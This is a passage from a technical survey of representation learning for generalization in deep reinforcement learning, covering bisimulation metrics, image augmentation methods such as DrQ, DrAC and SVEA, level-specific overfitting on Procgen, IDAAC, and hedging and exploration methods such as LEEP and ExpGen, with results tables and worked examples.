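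### Revised metrics and variational bisimulation

Other researchers have tried to fix the metric. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the on-policy version compares only average rewards. Suppose the policy chooses at random in each of two states between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1, but the action with reward 1 differs between the states. The average reward is 0.5 in both, so the metric can treat the states as identical even though the agent should act differently in them.

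The revised metric compares the rewards for every pair of actions and averages the differences, which gives at least 0.5 here. It also uses learned weights for immediate rewards and later states. On nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the original MICo and SimSR often did worse than DrQ-v2, the algorithm they were built on. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight of the tasks, and the revised SimSR beat it on all nine. On a task where an arm reaches for a small target, revising SimSR raised its return from 95 to 857.

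These experiments used three random seeds. They added no distractions, so they show better learning but not a better ability to ignore noise. The revised definition could even make noise harder to ignore. Comparing either of the two states with itself also gives at least 0.5, because the policy may choose a different action each time. The same is true of two images that differ only in their background.

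*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* targets the bisimulation relation directly instead of using distances. Its method, VIBES, trains features to predict the reward and their own next values. A second network, the adversary, predicts the next features from the full history of observations. If it predicts them better than the current features do, the encoder has lost useful information, and training pushes the encoder to recover it. Features that stored the whole history would also pass this test, so VIBES limits how much information the features can hold, which pushes the encoder to discard what it doesn't need.

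This table gives average returns over six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method | 599 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | 68 |

The adversary added 95 points. Without it, the method still predicts rewards and its own next features, and it keeps its feature vectors close to a standard length. This version resembles DeepMDP with normalization, and it matched HRSSM. This is consistent with what Luo and colleagues found about which components matter most, while the adversary's contribution is new.

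The largest gain was on a task where an arm must reach a randomly placed target. VIBES scored 930 and HRSSM 598. The paper suggests that many methods focus on what the agent can move and neglect the target, which would be another form of the traffic-light problem. This hypothesis doesn't explain every result, since Deep Bisimulation for Control also uses the reward but scored only 89.

In a robot-arm experiment, researchers measured how well agents ignored the background by finding the observations with the most similar features and counting how many had the same background. When the task was to lift a cube, the share was 8% for VIBES and 41% for DreamerV3, compared with about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 nevertheless performed about as well as VIBES, but it used three times as many learned parameters. A large enough model can store the background and still learn the task, at least when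 the scene behind the robot does not change during each episode.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) continues the work on distances by adding an on-policy bisimulation loss to a model that predicts its own features, so that the agent can plan without the irrelevant visual details. The findings of Luo and colleagues suggest comparing such a method with a baseline that uses only self-prediction and normalization.

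### The learning algorithm also affects what the agent ignores

Agents develop some invariances without any extra loss. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents to reach a goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices. One used DQN, which learns the value of each action, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The networks were the same except for their output layers, and both agents solved the maze.

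DQN gave similar features to positions that match under the maze's symmetry, even when their best moves differed. PPO gave similar features to positions with the same best move, and only 5% of the pairs that share a best move are also symmetric. A third agent learned values as DQN does but gathered data as PPO does, and its features resembled DQN's. This suggests that the learning objective caused the difference. However, symmetric positions in this maze also have equal values, so DQN may have grouped positions by value rather than by symmetry.

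On selected Atari games, algorithms whose features reflected the structure of the environment transferred better to new tasks. A plausible reason is that moving the goal can change the best move everywhere without changing the layout. An agent whose features record little beyond the best move may have discarded information it needs to find a new route.

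## What does image augmentation teach an agent to ignore?

Image augmentation teaches an agent to ignore changes that its designer decided in advance don't matter. During training, a program randomly alters the agent's images, for example by shifting them a few pixels, changing their colours or blending in another picture. The agent learns to treat the altered image like the original. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists augmentation as one of six main classes of methods for improving an agent's representation.

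### An invariance that the designer supplies

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state the condition that an alteration should meet. Let $f(s, \nu)$ be the altered version of image $s$, where $\nu$ holds the random settings, such as the direction and size of a shift. Then

$$Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, \nu), a) \quad \text{for every } s, a \text{ and } \nu,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in the situation that $s$ shows. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use a version for agents that learn a policy and a value for each state. Both the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ and the value $V(s)$ must stay the same when $f$ alters the image.

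Whether an alteration meets the condition depends on the task. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a game screen swaps left and right, so the action that was best before may now be the worst. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for moving right, where rotating the image may not preserve the reward.

Unlike methods that compare training environments, augmentation needs only one. It also avoids the problem with MISA's classifier, because each altered image has a partner showing the same state. The features of the two images can therefore be matched without hiding which states the agent visits. But the agent learns to ignore only the changes the designer thought to include, even if some of them matter for the task.

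### Faster learning on the training task

The simplest design, RAD (*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, 2020), feeds altered images to a standard algorithm and changes nothing else. On the DeepMind Control Suite, this quadrupled the performance of soft actor-critic trained from images. On three Procgen games, RAD beat PPO agents that had trained on twice as many levels.

DrQ, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, uses random shifts. It adds a border of 4 pixels to each side of an 84 × 84 image by repeating the edge pixels, then cuts out a random 84 × 84 window. The picture moves by up to 4 pixels in each direction. DrQ also uses several shifted copies of each image to steady the estimates of return. The agent learns $Q$ by comparing its estimate with a target made from the observed reward and the estimated value of the next image $s'$. DrQ averages this target over $K$ shifts:

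$$y = r + \gamma \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(s', \nu_k),\, a'_k\big),$$

where the policy picks action $a'_k$ after seeing the $k$-th shifted copy. It then averages the error over $M$ shifts of the current image. The main experiments used two shifts for each.

After 100,000 steps on a walking task, DrQ scored 612, while the best earlier image-based method in the comparison scored 428. Soft actor-critic scored 604 when it received the robot's true state instead of images. Shifts also reduced overfitting. Larger image encoders learned worse than smaller ones without shifts, but encoders ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters performed about equally well once shifts were added.

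All these DrQ scores come from the training task with its usual appearance. The shifts may have helped for some reason other than teaching a useful invariance, since the suite's cameras stay fixed relative to the robot. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) tested this with DrQ-v2, a successor from *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) that uses the same shifts. On a running task, an agent without shifts made no consistent progress. When the researchers used shifts for the first 500,000 steps and then switched them off, performance rose slightly. The shifts therefore seem to have helped mainly by preventing instability early in training.

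### How careless augmentation disrupts learning

Stronger alterations, such as random colours, can make learning unstable. According to *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, one cause is noise in the targets. Suppose the reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network values the next image at 120 in one set of colours and 80 in another. The same experience then gives a target of either 118.8 or 79.2, depending on the colours. Averaging the targets from two independent alterations halves the variance but does not eliminate it. The other cause is that an agent training only on altered images may struggle to learn the task at all.

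Algorithms that adjust the policy directly have a different problem. PPO reuses experience that a slightly older policy collected, and corrects for this with the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. RAD puts the altered image in the numerator, giving $\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s)) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$. Suppose the policy jumps with probability 80% on the original image and 40% on a grey copy. The ratio is then 0.5 although the policy hasn't changed.

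PPO also limits how far the ratio can usefully move, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. If the jump in this example turned out badly, this limit would remove it from the update, so the agent would learn nothing from the mistake. Raileanu and colleagues point out that using the altered image in both the numerator and denominator is also wrong, because the agent chose its action after seeing the original.

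Their method, DrAC, leaves PPO's own calculation alone and adds two penalties:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r \Big( \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s,\nu))\big] + \big(V(s) - V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2 \Big).$$

The first penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities for the two images, and the second grows with the difference between the two values. The weight $\alpha_r$ was 0.1 in the experiments.

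Agents trained for 25 million steps on each game in Procgen's easy setting. The table shows average returns over 10 seeds, as a percentage of PPO's. For RAD and DrAC, the researchers used whichever of eight image augmentations worked best on each game's test levels.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| RAD | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, value penalty only | 108 | 115 |
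| DrAC, policy penalty only | 118 | 127 |
| DrAC | 120 | 138 |

The averages don't show that RAD with grey images or random colour filters did much worse than PPO in three games. DrAC with the same alterations matched or beat PPO in those games.

### Performance under new appearances

SODA and SVEA aim to get the benefits of strong alterations without the instability. SODA, from *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, keeps augmentation out of policy learning and uses the altered images in a separate prediction task that trains the encoder.

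SVEA, from *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, computes the target $y$ from the unaltered next image. It then trains on both versions of the current image:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(f(s,\nu),a) - y\big)^2.$$

The policy trains only on unaltered images, but it shares its encoder with $Q$. SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of 30 combinations of task and alteration.

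The next table gives average returns over five tasks in tests with random colours and with the easier of the two sets of natural videos. A random convolution changes the image's colours and textures by passing it through a small random filter. An overlay blends an unrelated picture into the image.

| Method | Random colours | Natural videos |
|---|---|---|
| RAD | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ | 603 | 578 |
| SODA with convolution | 850 | 583 |
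| SODA with overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA with convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with overlay | 889 | 848 |

Fast learning on the training task didn't lead to high scores on these tests. Kostrikov and colleagues reported a score of 963 for DrQ after 500,000 steps on a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup. On the same task, a simpler version of DrQ scored 365 with random colours and 318 with videos.

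The table also shows how much the results depend on the designer's guess about which alteration to use. Convolution works well against new colours but leaves both methods weaker against videos, while overlays help against both kinds of change. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of methods that rely on a single alteration. Their method picks convolution or overlay at random for each image.

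Agents trained with DrAC also reacted less to backgrounds, but the effect was modest. Raileanu and colleagues replaced the background in Procgen images and measured how much the action probabilities changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for DrAC with automatically selected alterations.

### Saliency, depth and static images

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 add information about which parts of the image to use. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCPL, which uses saliency, a measure of how strongly each pixel affects the estimated return. For both original and altered images, SCPL blanks out all but the most influential pixels and trains the agent to give the remaining picture the same value as the whole. It also penalizes differences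 between the policy's actions on the original and altered images, as DrAC does, and trains the features to predict rewards and the next step's features.

| Method | Random colours | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 411 | 300 | 145 |
| SVEA | 895 | 848 | 467 |
| SGQN, an earlier saliency method | 870 | 906 | 747 |
| SCPL | 930 | 930 | 853 |

These averages cover five tasks, and SCPL's come from three seeds. Most of SCPL's advantage appears with the hard videos. On those, soft actor-critic with only the saliency and augmented-value losses scored 733. SVEA, which trains on augmented values without saliency, scored 467, so the saliency loss probably improved the score. Adding the policy penalty raised the score from 733 to 819, and adding the prediction losses raised it to 853. In a driving simulator, SCPL drove an average of 352 units of distance in unseen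 weather, compared with 208 for SGQN, but SCPL averaged 643 in the training weather.

Saliency measures what the agent currently relies on, so if the agent has learned to follow a spurious cue, the cue's pixels will be influential and the mask will keep them.

*DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) chooses which pixels to keep using only depth, so recolouring can't affect the choice. A depth camera records how far away each point is, and a network turns these distances into a mask over the colour image. The network learns the mask from the task's reward. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, DeGuV kept 82.5% of its training performance on average when colours, textures and brightness changed, compared with 43.1% for SVEA. It also had the highest average return, 311 against 200 for the next best method. On a lifting task, the mask kept about 16% of the image in both the easy and the hard test.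 Pham and colleagues also ran the lifting policy on a real arm without further training, but they report this as a demonstration and give no success rate. One limitation of using depth is that it can't distinguish a mark painted on a table from the table around it, since both are the same distance away.

For robots that learn from demonstrations, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, replace most of the artificial alterations with pictures of real or simulated scenes. They photograph a motionless scene from several angles, or under different lighting and clutter. The encoder learns to give pictures of the same state similar features:

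$$L_{\text{same}} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{different}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2\big),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the features of two pictures. The second loss applies to pictures with different states or goals, and pushes their features apart until they are far enough from each other. It lets the designer specify differences that the robot must *not* ignore. Further losses train the encoder to locate objects and work out how the camera moved. Meanwhile, the policy learns to copy the demonstrations.

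The static pictures are easier to collect than demonstrations because they need no robot actions. With the same large robot dataset, this training raised the success rate at unfamiliar camera angles from about 20% to 60% on putting a pen in a cup, and from about 30% to 70% on putting a book in a container. Yang and colleagues ran 20 real-world trials per method, so a 40-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences on single tasks are less certain.

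Across tasks and conditions, the full method had a success rate about 18% higher than a method that used generative models to alter the demonstrations. The generative models could produce views from around 30 degrees away but failed at more extreme angles. A greater variety of scenes also helped, and in one test success from new angles rose from 27% with 100 static scenes to 43% with 10,000.

### When colour marks the goal

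Suppose a table has two round marks, one red and one blue, which swap places at random between episodes. A robot gets a reward of 1 for going to the red mark and 0 for going to the blue one. The designer assumes colour is irrelevant to the task and adds an image augmentation that swaps red and blue half the time.

Take an image with red on the left. Going left is worth 1. After the exchange, the image looks exactly like a real one with red on the right, where going left is worth 0. The invariance condition then requires 1 to equal 0. An agent that fits the average of its training targets will learn these values:

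| Training images | Value of red mark | Value of blue mark | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1 | 0 | Always red |
| Altered only | 0.5 | 0.5 | Random |
| Half original, half altered | 0.75 | 0.25 | Always red |

A robot trained only on altered images can't learn the task. Mixing in originals, as SVEA does, lets it still choose correctly here but halves the difference in value between the marks. With a strong enough DrAC penalty, the robot would go left equally often whichever side the red mark was on, so it would succeed half the time.

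Suppose instead that one mark is a cross and the other a circle, and the robot earns reward for reaching the cross. Exchanging the colours no longer affects the value of any action. If the cross were red in every training image, the exchange would also be useful, because it would break that coincidence and the robot would have to learn the shape.

SVEA's robot experiments fall between these cases. A simulated arm had to reach a red mark, and training with random convolutions changed the colours of the whole scene, including the mark. SVEA still succeeded 89% of the time in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 60% for DrQ. This probably worked because there was only one mark, which stood out from the table in most colours. Random convolutions would have been much riskier if there had been a second mark that differed only in colour.

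The separation of content from style by Wang, Lin and colleagues carries a similar risk. Their method trains the policy's features to stay the same when the image's appearance changes and to predict their own next values. The colour of a goal mark changes with appearance and doesn't affect how the arm moves, so both losses encourage the agent to discard it.

### Choosing alterations automatically

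No single alteration suits every task. In Procgen, cropping worked best in about half of the games, but changing colours worked best in others. Similar-looking games could need different alterations. Raileanu and colleagues therefore tried to automate the choice. Before each update, their most successful method picks the alteration with the highest value of

$$\bar{R}(f) + c \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(f)}}.$$

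Here $\bar{R}(f)$ is the average training return after the last 10 updates that used alteration $f$, $N(f)$ is the number of times the method has chosen $f$, and $t$ is the total number of updates so far. The second term favours alterations the method has rarely tried, and $c$ sets the weight of this term.

The method reached 140% of PPO's return on unseen levels, about the same as DrAC's 138%, even though the researchers had used test levels to choose DrAC's alterations. Choosing alterations at random reached only 103%, but cropping in every game reached 133%, so most of the benefit was available without choosing an alteration for each game. Two methods that trained a network to choose or create the alterations did little better than PPO. *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021) treats both the alteration and the penalty weight $\alpha_r$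 as settings to tune during training.

Choosing alterations by their return can catch some mistakes. With the two round marks, swapping colours under a strong penalty would cut the robot's training success to 50%, and the method would soon stop choosing it. But a high return doesn't prove that an alteration meets the invariance condition. Mirroring was the best choice on unseen levels of the Procgen game BossFight, even though it swaps left and right.

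Choosing an alteration by training return fails completely when two features always occur together. Suppose the rewarded mark is always a red cross and the other is always a blue circle. One alteration swaps the colours, and another swaps the shapes. An agent trained with the first can earn full return by following the cross, and an agent trained with the second can earn it by following red. If the robot later meets a blue cross and a red circle, the first agent will go to the cross and the second to the circle, and only the designer knows which is right.

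## Do invariance penalties help across procedurally generated levels?

Image augmentation covers only the changes a designer thought of. Procedurally generated levels also differ in layout, length and enemy placement, and nobody can list every detail an agent might learn to rely on. Some researchers therefore treat each level as a separate environment and discourage the policy from using features specific to one level.

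### How agents memorize levels

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sonic the Hedgehog on 47 levels and tested them on 11 new ones. The agents earned reward by running to the right. Saliency maps showed that they relied heavily on the timer in the corner of the screen. Because the game is deterministic, an agent that repeats the same moves is always in the same place at the same time, so it can pick its next move from the timer alone. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

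When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The agents also relied on clouds and background textures, which move left as the character moves right. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, meaning that the agent relies on parts of the observation that accompany progress in the training levels but do not affect how the game works.

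"Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning" models an observation as $h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$, where $f$ represents the state $s$ the same way in every level and $g_\theta$ represents it in a way that depends on the level $\theta$. In a linear control task like the one Sonar and colleagues later used, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific values.

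### Why value estimates need level-specific detail

Agents can learn such features even when no timer is visible. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) traces part of the problem to the value estimate, which PPO learns alongside the policy, usually from the same features.

Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game that pays 10 for reaching a goal on the right. Two levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A trained PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue level in 50. With their discount factor of 0.999, the opening views have different values:

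$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76, \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

The best action in both levels is to move right, so the policy doesn't need to distinguish them. But estimating value accurately does require distinguishing them, and the background colour is an easy way to do that. If the policy shares features with the value estimate, it may come to depend on the background too.

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels did better on unseen ones but had larger errors in their value estimates. This correlation is weak evidence that accurate values harm the policy, because adding levels makes values harder to memorize and could improve generalization for other reasons. Stronger evidence comes from one Ninja level, where the value estimate of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during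 the episode, as it would if the agent could predict how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such pattern.

### Separate networks, advantages and an adversary

Simply giving the policy its own network works badly. In earlier work, such agents hardly learned some of the games, probably because the policy's training signal is too sparse and noisy to produce good features from images. Raileanu and Fergus therefore also train the policy network to predict the advantage. The advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour from the same position, so it should depend less on how much of the level remains.

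Their method, IDAAC, repeats these steps:

1. Play the training levels with the current policy.
2. Use a separate value network to calculate the advantage of each action taken.
3. Train the policy network to choose better actions and to predict these advantages.
4. Train a classifier to tell which of two observations from the same episode came first, using only the policy network's features. Train the features to make the classifier's answer as uncertain as possible.
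5. Train the value network to predict returns, without changing the policy network.

The policy network maximizes

$$J = J_\pi + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[(A_\theta(s,a) - \hat A)^2\big] - \alpha_i L_E,$$

$$L_E = -\tfrac12 \log D(z_i, z_j) - \tfrac12 \log\big(1 - D(z_i, z_j)\big).$$

Here $J_\pi$ is PPO's policy objective, $S$ is a bonus for varied actions, $A_\theta$ is the predicted advantage and $\hat A$ is its target. $D$ is the classifier's probability that the observation with features $z_i$ came first, and $L_E$ is lowest when that probability is one half. The reasoning is that if the order of observations can't be predicted from their features, the number of steps remaining can't be either. A version called DAAC omits the classifier.

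### Most of the gain comes without the invariance penalty

The researchers used Procgen's standard easy test, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps. This table gives average scores over 16 games and 10 seeds, as a percentage of PPO's.

| Method | Main change | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-FM | Random filters on the image | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | Noise and a limit on information | 103.4 | 102.9 |
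| Mixreg | Blended observations | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| PLR | Replays levels that offer the most learning | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | Automatically chosen augmentation | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | Separate phases for policy and value | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Separate networks, predicted advantage | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | DAAC with the classifier | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The classifier added 1.4 points on unseen levels, about half a standard error, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from the invariance penalty. The rest of the method clearly helped. Predicting advantages and using separate networks both seem to matter, because DAAC, which does both, beat a version whose policy network predicted values instead of advantages and a version that predicted advantages with a single shared network.

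The average also depends heavily on bigfish, where IDAAC scored five times as much as PPO, and plunder, where it scored more than four times as much. In maze, IDAAC scored 5.6 on unseen levels and PPO scored 5.5. IDAAC scored only 6.4 in training, against PPO's 9.1, so its gap between training and unseen levels was smaller because it did worse on the training levels. In heist, IDAAC's 3.5 on unseen levels was close to the 3.15 that Keshari later measured for random play.

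Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, checked Raileanu and Fergus's explanation by measuring what the features contain. With separate networks, a PPO agent's policy features held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while its value features held 35% more. This fits the explanation. However, the policy features also held 37% more information about the value. Separation seems to remove clues to the level's identity from the policy features without removing information about value in general.

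### Can a policy's features hide the level completely?

Mixreg, the blending method in the table, discourages abrupt distinctions between levels. It might combine 70% of one image with 30% of another and train the agent to give the mixture a value made up in the same proportions. Other methods try to limit level-specific information more directly, and Garcin and colleagues prove a bound that supports this aim:

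$$\text{Gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z; L)}.$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z; L)$ is the information that the policy's features carry about the level, and no value exceeds $D/2$ in absolute value. Suppose values lie between 0 and 10, so $D = 20$, and there are 200 levels. If the features identify the level perfectly, they carry $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats, and the bound allows a gap of up to 4.6. If they carry only 0.1 nats, it allows at most 0.63.

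But a good policy may be unable to reach zero, for the same reason that MISA's classifier could hide which room the robot was in. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. If 10% of parts are defective in one level and 30% in another, even features that only separate good parts from defective ones carry some information about the level.

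Garcin and colleagues nevertheless find that training policies to favour features shared across levels helps, and that this matters more than the exact quantity the training targets. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026), however, argues that many methods for removing information are unreliable in unseen tasks. Its policy network learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the state and generalized significantly better on Procgen tasks.

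### When each level supplies too little data

Comparing levels directly also requires enough data from each one. In the door game, the lamp's success rate differed by 20 points between the two training environments. With 1,000 plays in each, the star's success rate would typically differ by about 2 points by chance, so the lamp's larger difference would be easy to detect. With only 10 plays in each, the typical chance difference would be about 18 points, so a test could easily reject the star or keep the lamp.

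Procgen agents often have little recent data from each level. In the experiments of Raileanu and Fergus, an agent collected 16,384 steps between updates, or about 82 for each of 200 levels. That is less than two runs through the longer Ninja level. Older data don't help, because they come from earlier policies that earned different returns. A penalty on unequal returns would therefore penalize chance differences in returns as well as real differences in difficulty. More training levels give the agent more variety but leave even less data for each level.

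IDAAC's classifier avoids this problem because it compares observations within an episode and doesn't estimate anything about a particular level. But the penalty discourages the representation from encoding any sign of elapsed time, including useful ones. In heist, for example, an agent that holds a key is probably further into the episode than one that doesn't, but it needs to know whether it has the key. The best weight for this penalty in the researchers' search was 0.001, the smallest value they tried. They expect the penalty to help mainly in games where the agent sees only part of a level and levels vary in length.

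### Telling the critic which level it is in

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to the value estimate, giving the level's index to the critic and leaving the policy unchanged.

This is because PPO scores an action by comparing its return with the critic's estimate. If the critic can't distinguish an easy level from a hard one, its estimate falls between the average returns of the two. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in an easy level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. An agent that chooses each action equally often averages 0.8 in the easy level, 0.2 in the hard one and 0.5 overall.

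| Level and action | Reward | Compared with overall average | Compared with level's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy level, worst action | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hard level, best action | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

With the overall average as its baseline, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the worst action in the easy level and less likely to repeat the best action in the hard one. These errors cancel on average, and Liu and colleagues prove that agents in this simple setting eventually learn the best action with either baseline. But an agent learns from individual samples and has limited training time, so the errors can slow its learning.

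Across all 16 Procgen games, a critic with a separate output for each training level raised the normalized return on unseen levels by 40.8% over a shared critic. Giving the critic the level's index in a different way raised it by 21.2%. The agent doesn't need the index at test time because the critic is not used to choose actions. These gains came without any penalty on the policy's features, which is further evidence that much of the difficulty on Procgen comes from how agents learn values.

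### The case for hedging

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) question whether a fixed policy that works in every training level is the right target. They imagine a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. But in a new zoo it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, and then looking through the windows would be better.

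The map shows where the otters are in every zoo, so it is not a spurious cue, and a test for invariance would keep it. The robot can't read new maps reliably because it hasn't seen enough maps.

Ghosh and colleagues describe this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent can't see the whole state, and here the hidden part is which set of rules applies. Given training data $\mathcal{D}$, many decision processes $M$ remain possible, and the expected test return of a policy is its average over them:

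$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

The best policy for this average may not be the best policy for any process in it. Suppose two sets of rules are equally likely. Action 1 earns 1 under the first set and −2 under the second, action 2 earns the reverse, and waiting earns 0. An agent that doesn't know which set applies does best by waiting, because each of the other actions earns −0.5 on average. If it knew, it would do better by taking the action that earns 1.

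When an agent is uncertain, it can also be worth trying something else after a failure. In one experiment, an agent guessed what an image showed and lost 1 point for each wrong guess until it got the answer right. A standard agent learned to give one fixed answer per image, so when it was wrong about a new image, it repeated the mistake until the episode ended. An agent that tried the labels from most to least likely did much better. An agent without memory should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If one label has a 90% chance and another 10%, it should choose them about 75% and 25% of the time.

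Keshari's results for heist fit this argument. The trained agents averaged 2.88 on unseen levels when they sampled their actions and 0.45 when they always took the most likely one. Keshari suggests that always taking the most likely action can trap an agent in a failing routine, but didn't isolate the cause. In fruitbot, however, agents did better when they took the most likely action.

Invariance and hedging are compatible. If one policy is best under every set of rules consistent with the data, the agent can follow it without hedging. For example, an agent that has learned to recognize keys of any colour can ignore a key's colour. Finding the way through an unfamiliar maze is harder because the right moves depend on the maze.

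Ghosh and colleagues turned the argument into a method called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels of maze, heist and dodgeball, and matched it on bigfish. When the agents trained on only 50 mazes, PPO's test return fell below that of its untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

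### Exploration during training and at test time

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by exploring more during training. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a 5 × 5 grid where the agent always starts in one corner during training and in another at test. Agents that occasionally acted at random solved the training task but often failed from the new corner, while agents that sought out actions they had rarely tried reliably learned the best route from both. The agents stored a separate value for every square and action, so no feature learning was involved.

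EDE, a method for Procgen, trains several value estimators and explores where they disagree. It uses only the disagreement that more data could resolve, leaving out the unavoidable uncertainty about which level the agent is in. Exploring with both kinds of uncertainty gave much worse results. EDE beat IDAAC on the median score across games and roughly matched it on the mean. EDE chooses actions directly from its value estimates, so separating the policy from the values can't be the only way to generalize well.

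Exploration methods designed for a single task don't always work on other tasks. On Procgen, *Explore-Go* (2024) begins each training episode with up to 200 exploratory steps. The agent learned more slowly than PPO, in part because it didn't train on the data from those steps.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, argue that some tasks also need exploration at test time. They hid the walls and the goal in Procgen's maze, which removed almost everything that distinguishes one maze from another on screen. An agent with memory still solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, presumably by bumping into walls until it could recognize the maze, but it did about as well as random play on new ones. Removing level-specific detail from the image did not stop the agent from memorizing levels.

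Their method, ExpGen, trains one policy only to visit as many different situations as possible. This behaviour transferred well. With 200 training mazes, the policy scored 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, while an agent trained on the task's reward scored 38.8% lower. ExpGen also trains ten ordinary agents. At test time, it takes an action if enough of them agree on it, and otherwise explores for a random number of steps. This table gives scores on unseen levels.

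| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Bigfish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Starpilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

ExpGen's largest gains came in maze and heist, where IDAAC had barely improved on PPO. IDAAC did much better in bigfish, and using IDAAC agents inside ExpGen kept most of the advantages of both. LEEP's low score in starpilot shows that hedging can hurt performance in a game that rewards quick, decisive action. ExpGen also needs eleven trained networks, so it uses more computation than the single agents it is compared with.

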